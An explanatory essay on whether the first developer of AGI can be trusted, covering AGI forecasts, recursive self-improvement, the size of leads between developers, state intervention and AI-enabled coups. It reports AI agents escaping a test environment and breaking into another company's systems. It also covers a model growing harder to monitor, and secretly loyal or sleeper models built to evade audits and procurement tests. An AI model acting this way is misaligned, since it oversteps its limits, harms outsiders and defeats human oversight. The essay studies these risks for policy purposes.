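# Should the first organisation to build AGI be trusted with it? The debate and the legislative response

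## What AGI is and why its first builder raises a question of trust

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Cognitive work is more or less anything a person can do at a desk, such as drafting a contract, finding the fault in a program, planning an experiment or keeping a company's accounts. A developer with AGI could run many copies at once, and so have the work of a large skilled workforce done without hiring one. Only a few organisations have the money and the computers to try to build AGI, and one of them may well succeed some time before the others. Philosophers and AI researchers have long argued over whether that organisation should be free to use its lead as it likes, and legislators have now joined the argument.

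Superintelligence (ASI) is a system well beyond the best humans in most cognitive fields. A chess program falls far short of this because it beats humans in only one field. A single system that outdid the best physicists at physics and the best trial lawyers at law would be a candidate. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Inc. Russia reported that the original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. It also reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and that all the main ones had succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not yet recognised this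 one.

Elon Musk, who controls a rival developer, wrote that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no machine can yet drive a car in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Driving is partly a bodily skill, so LeCun's example is not quite relevant to the definition. Musk's case is weaker, though, because he named no model and gave no specific evidence, as El Cronista noted in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Even this proof is little evidence of ability in other fields.

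Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to complete an assignment (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). OpenAI had not intended that, so the agents were misaligned. But if a general's model planned a coup exactly as he asked, it would be aligned. The term does not specify whose aims the system pursues, and much of the argument about the first AGI builder is about that question.

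### Why progress might become very fast

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human work. A model might propose a change to a training method, write the code and run the experiment. The improved model would then do the same, faster. So far, this has happened only in part. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

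An intelligence explosion is the period of very fast AI progress that such a loop could drive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, bases its case on growth rates. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computation used in the most notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Anthropic informally estimates that refinements after training add another factor of three. Together, these gains improve the best models as if developers were scaling up their training computation more than thirtyfold a year. This makes little difference to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the world's research. Once AI labour is comparable with human labour, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI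 rate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress could then fit into less than a decade.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the growth of training computation in 2022–2024 ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year, and any of the trends may end before AI matches human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also concede that fields with slow or costly experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, made a related point about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI agents take over AI research and build ever more capable successors. He expects real-world inertia to delay any complete change in society, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of reporting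 by the *Guardian*.

Even a weaker version would matter, because institutions do not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Parliaments and courts would be under similar time pressure, and the people inside the leading developer would be making decisions that nobody outside had time to examine.

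### Why nobody agrees that AGI has arrived

Part of the dispute over the term "AGI" is about its original meaning. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, point out that researchers coined it for systems with robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Others have since redefined it in economic terms or defined it by high scores on standard tests.

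The rival definitions describe different machines. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds tests of machine reasoning, asks whether a system can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that automated most office work but needed a huge number of examples to learn an unfamiliar trade would meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) describes his proposal to train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Nearly everyone would fail that test, so it seems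 to require more than ordinary human ability.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to "about this model", and that he personally believed OpenAI had reached it. The company made no such formal claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and declared that AGI had arrived. Neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society complained in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

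The most quoted evidence was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which a system must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard software set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% under one that preserves its internal reasoning from one request to the next (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The lower score is the one to compare with earlier models, and it is still far above the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored under the same conditions (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). ARC Prize nonetheless declined to call Astra AGI, because the test's environments have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the world.

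Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but said that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI and that he expected Astra to struggle with open-ended tasks. He was harsher about Huang. In remarks quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Marcus said that Astra "still falls short" by conventional definitions and met one or two points of his own ten-point definition. Fortune (2026) reported that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to announce AGI, since his company sells the chips. Huang plainly has such an incentive, but that does not make his claim false.

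OpenAI's own numbers are perhaps the better check on Brockman. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Those are strong results for software, but they don't show that it outperforms people at most valuable work. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester does accept that AGI is here, but its "competent AGI" works within a specific domain under close supervision. Many people would hesitate to call that general.

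A newer model has come closer to AGI. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on his site One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and judged that the model was "almost" there. It wrote six working games for a tiny keyboard that had no public instructions, and planned a small business after reading the public agendas of 201 local governments, yet it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. This is one user's trial, with early access from the developer, but it has the merit of setting a definition before judging the model.

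### How near it is, and who might get there

Forecasts for AGI itself differ by years. In October 2026 Hassabis put it at 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he had said five to ten years in December 2025, and that he admitted some of his urgent language is meant to make governments pay attention. Inc. Russia reports that his colleague Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% in November 2026.

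Forecasters on the public platform Metaculus expected AGI later, giving a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). That figure dates from early 2026, before Astra, and TechBullion is not a strong source. Still, the median on what appears to be the same question was mid-2030 in February 2025, so these forecasters seem to have moved their date later over a period when Hassabis was moving his closer.

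Forecasters disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Legg's earlier 50% forecast was for what he calls minimal AGI, an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which could also do things like devise new scientific theories, three to six years later, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. That would put full AGI in the early 2030s, close to the Metaculus date, though the Metaculus question includes robotics tests that Legg's minimal AGI would not need to pass. As of December 2026, there is no agreed date for AGI's arrival, but there is a serious chance it will arrive within a few years, which is about the time it takes to pass a major law and put it into effect.

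These are the developers most likely to be first:

- OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against returns to shareholders. A non-profit foundation controls it. When the company restructured in October 2025 the foundation held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%; investment since then will have changed the proportions.
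- Anthropic, maker of Claude, is also a public benefit corporation. Its founders, staff and outside investors own it, with Amazon and Google among the investors.
- Google DeepMind, maker of Gemini, belongs wholly to Alphabet, a listed company in which the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes.
- Meta is a listed company too, and Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of its votes.
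- xAI, maker of Grok, became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and Musk controls both.
- In China the leaders include DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and remains under its founder Liang Wenfeng; the listed company Alibaba; and Moonshot AI, which has private investors. The Chinese state has means of influence over all of them that a share register does not record.

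A government could also build AGI itself, or take over a company that was close to doing so. Otherwise, very few people may control the organisation that builds it first. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, one or two individuals can outvote all other shareholders combined. OpenAI and Anthropic have more complex governance arrangements, whose strength depends on their charters and boards.

### What it would mean to trust the first builder

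People who say that they trust a developer with AGI, or don't, may be answering any of three questions.

One question is whether the developer can keep the system under control. This is a technical question that outsiders can, in principle, test. The record of 2026 is mixed at best. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. It later abandoned the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That decision counts in the company's favour, but it also suggests that the problem remains unsolved.

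Another question is whether the developer will use the power fairly. Good engineering doesn't ensure this and may even make matters worse, since a system that reliably does what its owner wants is more useful to a bad owner. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by the AI. They argue that aligned AI can't be left to solve every other problem, because some problems arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only while nobody has an overwhelming advantage. They are responding to a common view that humanity will lose control for good if alignment fails, and that aligned AI will solve any remaining problems if it succeeds. If that view were right, whether the AI can be controlled would be nearly the only question worth asking.

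The last question is whether the developer has any right to hold such power, however able and well-meaning it may be. Senator Bernie Sanders raised it in September 2026 when he said that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" could not be left to settle humanity's future. People who never chose the developer, and who have no way to remove it, would depend on its goodwill. One can reply that companies have always built powerful technologies without asking the public first, and that a developer which does great good with AGI will have justified itself by results. But good results, safety tests and a record of good behaviour do not amount to authorisation from the people affected.

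Outsiders currently depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "Take our word for it" about the company's far more capable upcoming models in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). The US government reviewed Astra before its release, but under a voluntary framework that the White House does not plan to publish, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe has no pre-release check.

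Legislators who want firmer measures have three main options. Disclosure and audit rules would let developers build AGI but require them to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and let independent examiners check their claims. Licensing would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing a model above a certain level of capability or computation. A ban would forbid the development of superintelligence, and Sanders announced a bill for a permanent one on the day OpenAI released Astra.

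## How being first could turn into lasting power

The first company to sell a new technology usually earns high profits until competitors catch up. People who worry about the first AGI builder think recursive self-improvement might let that builder stay ahead. Suppose a developer automates its research, speeding it up many times over. A rival a few months behind is still working at the old speed, so in those months the developer's systems become far better than the rival's. The developer then uses them to acquire wealth, weapons or influence that nobody else can match, and the rival's own AGI comes too late to threaten the developer's position.

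### The argument for dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to let a project dominate the world. In his account, whether any project gets one depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days, one project will probably finish before any other starts, but over decades rivals will have time to copy each other and several will probably get there together. Bostrom thought a transition lasting months or years could produce either outcome.

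Bostrom also discussed the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb and may have had such an advantage. It could perhaps have built up its arsenal and threatened to attack any state that began a weapons programme, but it did not, and the Soviet test of 1949 ended the monopoly. So a large lead does not automatically result in domination. Bostrom expected superintelligence to weaken the restraints that applied in the 1940s, since whoever had it could be surer of winning and would lose less in the attempt.

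Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, gives a more recent version of the argument in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026). The note begins with the practical alignment question of whose instructions an AGI will follow when its written rules are unclear, and who may change those rules. The most obvious choice is the project's own governing board. The board would then control the AGI and, by default, the more capable systems that the AGI goes on to build. If an intelligence explosion took the project to superintelligence before anyone else could react, the board would control a system that no one could resist.

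Forethought suggests that such a project might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop others from developing superintelligence through sabotage, persuasion or force. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had meant to create one. The project might hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but that would be its own choice. Forethought admits that all this is speculative, and describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications are. The note explains clearly how domination could happen but does little to establish how likely it is.

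Whether being first leads to lasting power depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how concentrated it is, meaning how far the project can get without help from outsiders. A developer that has to buy each new generation of chips from a factory in Taiwan must keep its suppliers willing to sell, which gives them some power over it. It would not need to bargain with anybody if it could become much more capable using only the chips it already had.

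### What a three-month lead is worth

A hypothetical example shows why speed matters so much. Two developers are three months apart and work at the same pace. The leader automates its research and speeds up to some multiple of its old pace. The follower does the same three months later.

If automation brings no speed-up, the leader stays three months ahead. If research runs at 10 times its former pace, the leader makes 30 months of progress before the follower automates anything. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* illustrates the scale with just 24 months of progress on Claude. In late 2023 Claude was a chatbot that could not look at a photo, and by late 2025 Anthropic said it could work alone on a piece of software for more than 30 hours. At 50 times the former pace, the leader would make twelve and a half years of progress in three months. Twelve and a half years ago, nobody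 had yet invented the transformer, the design on which today's language models are built.

But the follower speeds up too. Once both developers work at the faster pace, the gap between them stops growing, and the follower stays three months behind by the calendar. If progress slows because the easy discoveries have run out, the follower reaches the same level three months after the leader. The leader's advantage therefore lasts about as long as the explosion, plus three months. To keep its power for longer, the leader must use that time to do something the follower cannot undo, such as disabling the follower's data centres or getting a government to close them.

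In practice, the speed-up would probably come in stages and might differ between the two developers. A follower could catch up sooner by stealing the leader's model, while a leader could pull further ahead by spending its extra revenue on chips. But the example shows why a developer in this position would find it hard to stop. At 10 times the ordinary pace, a six-week pause for safety work would mean losing what would ordinarily be more than a year of progress.

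### How large the leads are now

Current leads seem to be short. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that he called this "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) gives similar figures from an AFP report. Amodei had an interest in describing leads as short, because that makes his delay look like a bigger sacrifice. But he did not claim that Anthropic was well ahead, even though he had an interest in telling investors so.

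The lead also seems to change hands, and no developer appears to be escaping its competitors. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that Anthropic moved narrowly ahead earlier in 2026, but OpenAI then came close behind by some measures, while many businesses turned to cheap open-weight models from China for simpler tasks. (The trained parameters of an open-weight model are public, so anyone with the hardware can run it.) On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which it says ranks first on an index of coding agents.

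However, these comparisons use public models, and the ones that matter most for this argument may be private. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and used such models in its own research. Its rivals presumably have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than it looks.

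A developer can also give up its lead. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A developer that wanted to dominate would look much the same from outside, because it would also keep its best model from the public, but it would go on using that model to build the next one.

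At today's pace of AI progress, a lead of a few months is far too short to achieve world domination, but it might be enough if progress were 10 or 50 times faster. Much therefore depends on whether AI is speeding up AI research, and on whether that effect can grow.

### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure the speed of research. If Claude leads a quarter of the projects but people still have to do the slowest part of each one, overall progress might hardly change.

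Anthropic also publishes an estimate of how much AI speeds up its research, because its safety policy has a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a fuller, private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that it might plausibly be past two overall. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

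METR's staff then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main evidence was an index that combines scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

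The figure should be treated with care. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If both the doubling and the 1.4 are right, Anthropic may be accelerating more than its rivals, as the argument for dominance requires. But METR also suggested more mundane explanations, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR rightly regarded this as very weak evidence,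 since a company whose staff were all working 12 times as fast would surely show more than a doubling.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement.

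On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its doubling threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in a document dated the day before, Anthropic had said with some uncertainty that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the one to investors is about where the company's research is heading and the earlier one is about a single model.

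### Why a doubling is not yet an explosion

The argument that being first leads to dominance depends on each improvement in AI bringing the next one sooner. If AI doubled the pace of research once and then had no further effect, a three-month lead would amount to six months of progress at the old pace, which would not be enough to dominate the world.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when that would happen. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even though the number of researchers and the amount of computation stay fixed. Their condition is that three quantities, multiplied together, come to more than one:

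return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the ratio at 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points. The remaining quantity, how much a model that is one point better raises research productivity, must therefore be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%. Discoveries get harder as algorithms improve, and each further point requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient. If a better model adds less than that to research productivity, the next point takes longer to reach than the last one did.

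The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is probably an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is only about 9% a point. The feedback loop therefore existed but was too weak to sustain itself.

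This calculation probably understates the current effect, because it averages over more than a year and the latest models help researchers far more than earlier ones did. It also predates METR's findings at Anthropic. If the employees' newer claim of a 12-fold gain were true, the result would be close to 15%, though that claim is weak evidence. Two METR staff members co-wrote the paper, and in a separate METR note (2026) they called their estimate a loose first draft and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

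There are good reasons to think an acceleration might not last. AI may help with only some parts of the work, and some improvements have a limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, an AI can at most double the program's speed. Better algorithms may also need more computation before they show any benefit, in which case a developer with brilliant automated researchers would still have to wait for new data centres. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding more agents to a problem produces more and more repetition. METR saw no evidence that Anthropic would face major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but its view of them changed several times during the assessment, and it had no confidence in that conclusion.

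Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that AI might improve very quickly at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at everything else. This matters a great deal for dominance, because a developer could then have an AI that is better at mathematics than any person and still be unable to run a factory or win a war. They think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still do harm, since success at breaking into computer systems is also easy to check, but it would fall far short of automating 99% of the economy.

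Forecasters have tended to expect less acceleration than METR found. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The post suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That seems too confident, because the trend is about a year old and rests on one company's scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* more cautiously says that a system able to design its own successor without human help does not exist yet and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

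### Whether a government would step in

Even during a very fast intelligence explosion, a company would have its offices, staff and data centres in a country with police and an army. Forethought therefore thinks a private company is less likely than a state to become a world government. The company's home government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over, or threaten to, once it is clearly becoming too powerful.

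This is a strong objection to the idea that a company could outgrow the state, but it depends on the government noticing in time. McCandlish himself wrote that policymakers find it hard to tell how fast AI is progressing, because most of the research happens inside the developers. A government that learned about a breakthrough from a product launch might be months late, and in the example above, three months was worth up to twelve and a half years. By then, officials might also rely on the company's systems for intelligence or defence, which would give them less reason to act against it and less ability to do so.

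If the government did act in time, it would be running a state project with the same technology. Forethought expects governments to intervene like this and worries that they would rush. Nationalising the company would stop its executives from dominating the world, but the government could then do so itself, and no police force has authority over a national government.

Other countries might still restrain the leader. They could threaten war, or cut off parts that the leader needs to make advanced chips, and demand a copy of the model in return for stopping. The chip threat is credible because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a cutoff would work slowly because it wouldn't affect chips the leader had already installed. It would therefore matter little in an intelligence explosion that ran for a few months on existing hardware.

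Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a faster remedy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that no major power would allow a rival to get a monopoly on superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. The threatened states would sabotage the project, and could begin with covert cyberattacks on its training runs, then bomb its data centres if that failed. Since every state can foresee this, none should try for a monopoly. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

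One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas automated AI research looks from the outside like any other use of a data centre. Even with eleven weeks of access and Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not tell whether the company was progressing at 1.3 or 3 times its old speed. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less, so it might attack an ordinary training run by mistake or wait until the leader was too strong to attack.

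It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Bombing a data centre destroys the chips, but the developer can keep copies of the model and the code elsewhere and start again. The attacker would have to keep striking, and striking American or Chinese territory risks a war between nuclear powers. A government may doubt that its rival would take that risk over a suspicion about software. Deterrence doesn't seem to require certainty, though, and a cyberattack that quietly spoils a training run seems much less likely to start a war than a missile. This makes covert sabotage the most believable part of the proposal. But it only delays the leader, which will put more effort into hiding its research if it expects sabotage.

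The prospect of domination could make rivals more dangerous. Forethought warns that countries left out of the leading project might steal its model, take shortcuts on the safety of their own, or attack. It proposes giving them major benefits from AGI and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Those assurances would be hard to believe if the leader could later break them without fear of punishment, so they would have to come before it had a decisive advantage, while other states could still enforce them.

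## How a developer's leaders could misuse AGI

Even if a developer had a long lead, its chief executive would need many of its staff to go along with any attempt to seize power. Presidents, generals and even dictators have always had the same problem, because they need soldiers to hold the weapons, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, any of whom may refuse, work slowly or warn someone. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives the example of Ghana in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers took power there but governed so unpopularly that they ended up handing it back to a more democratic regime.

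Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that the outcome of a military coup depends on what soldiers expect each other to do. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most will side with whoever they think will win. A few battalions that capture the radio station and announce victory can succeed even if most of the army prefers the old government, because each unit thinks the others have already changed sides. But plotters still have to recruit those battalions, and that very rarely happens in established democracies.

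An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three things that would make such a coup more likely: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

### How large an AI workforce could be

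Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single AI company could afford to run enough AI to do the work of between 5 million and 50 billion people. This assumes that AI will by then use computation as efficiently as the human brain does. The range is entirely due to uncertainty about the brain's computation, which estimates put at between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. On those estimates, the company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of the AI at human speed. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American works about 1,800, so the copies would do the work of almost five times as many people.

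About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. The range would give one company between a quarter and 2,500 times as many workers. Even the lower figure would be plenty for a project focused on weapons or hacking. The estimate also depends on AI outperforming the best human experts. A coup may need physical force as well. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but robots would have to improve greatly before they could replace soldiers.

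### Workers who answer to one leader

A developer's leaders have to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but they can have AI systems trained to be loyal to them. Forethought does not expect AI systems to obey leaders slavishly by default, since there will be pressure to make them follow the law and ordinary ethics. It worries that commercial or military urgency could override that pressure.

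In one of its scenarios, a company trains AI systems to replace its senior engineers and has them follow any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits too, but management argues that these would harm productivity. The AI engineers will then carry out orders that are wrong but legal, which may include building a hidden loyalty into the next model. The scenario is easier to believe because nobody is planning a coup when they make the decision that later allows one. In a military version, an army under threat rushes to buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority.

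AI agents have already taken over much of the work inside the developers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Humans still set the broad direction of research and decide what to train and release. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, are mainly worried about AI escaping human control. But the figures also matter for keeping a chief executive in check, because an engineer who would once have received a suspicious order, and perhaps reported it, might no longer see it.

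### Secret loyalties

Other people can see whom an openly loyal AI system obeys, which is a drawback for a plotter. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users.

Forethought describes how such a loyalty might spread. A chief executive replaces the company's engineers with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation builds the same loyalty into the next, until the company's models are designing or running military equipment. The executive has to give the order only once, and no other human has to hear it. An army might test its robots carefully before buying them, but the compromised models would have been working for years on how to pass the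 tests.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this. By early 2025 they had built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Kwon and colleagues report that it is already possible to train open-weight models with secret loyalties that go undetected when auditors, like the fourth team, can only question the model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard tests also recently failed to distinguish normal models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

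Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That would count as a secret loyalty only if someone had intended it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes loyalties ranging from a fixed response set off by a narrow trigger to a model that continually judges when and how to help its principal. A coup would probably require something close to the latter, so the demonstrations so far do not show that anyone could stage one this way.

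In the interview with AXRP, Davidson says that a company would find it very hard to get away with giving a model a secret loyalty today. Models are unreliable, training leaves records, and somebody might invent a better test years later and run it on a stored copy. A modern army would also use hundreds of specialised AI systems, not copies of one chatbot, and contractors would review the designs. A secretly loyal model might be unable to control them all without leaving a visible flaw. But Davidson suggests that controlling 10% of the forces would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

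### Exclusive access to the best systems

Executives could also keep the strongest AI for themselves. They would have a defensible reason, since a model that can design weapons or break into computer systems is dangerous to release. Forethought worries that a handful of people would then have expert help with hacking, weapons and political strategy that nobody else could match.

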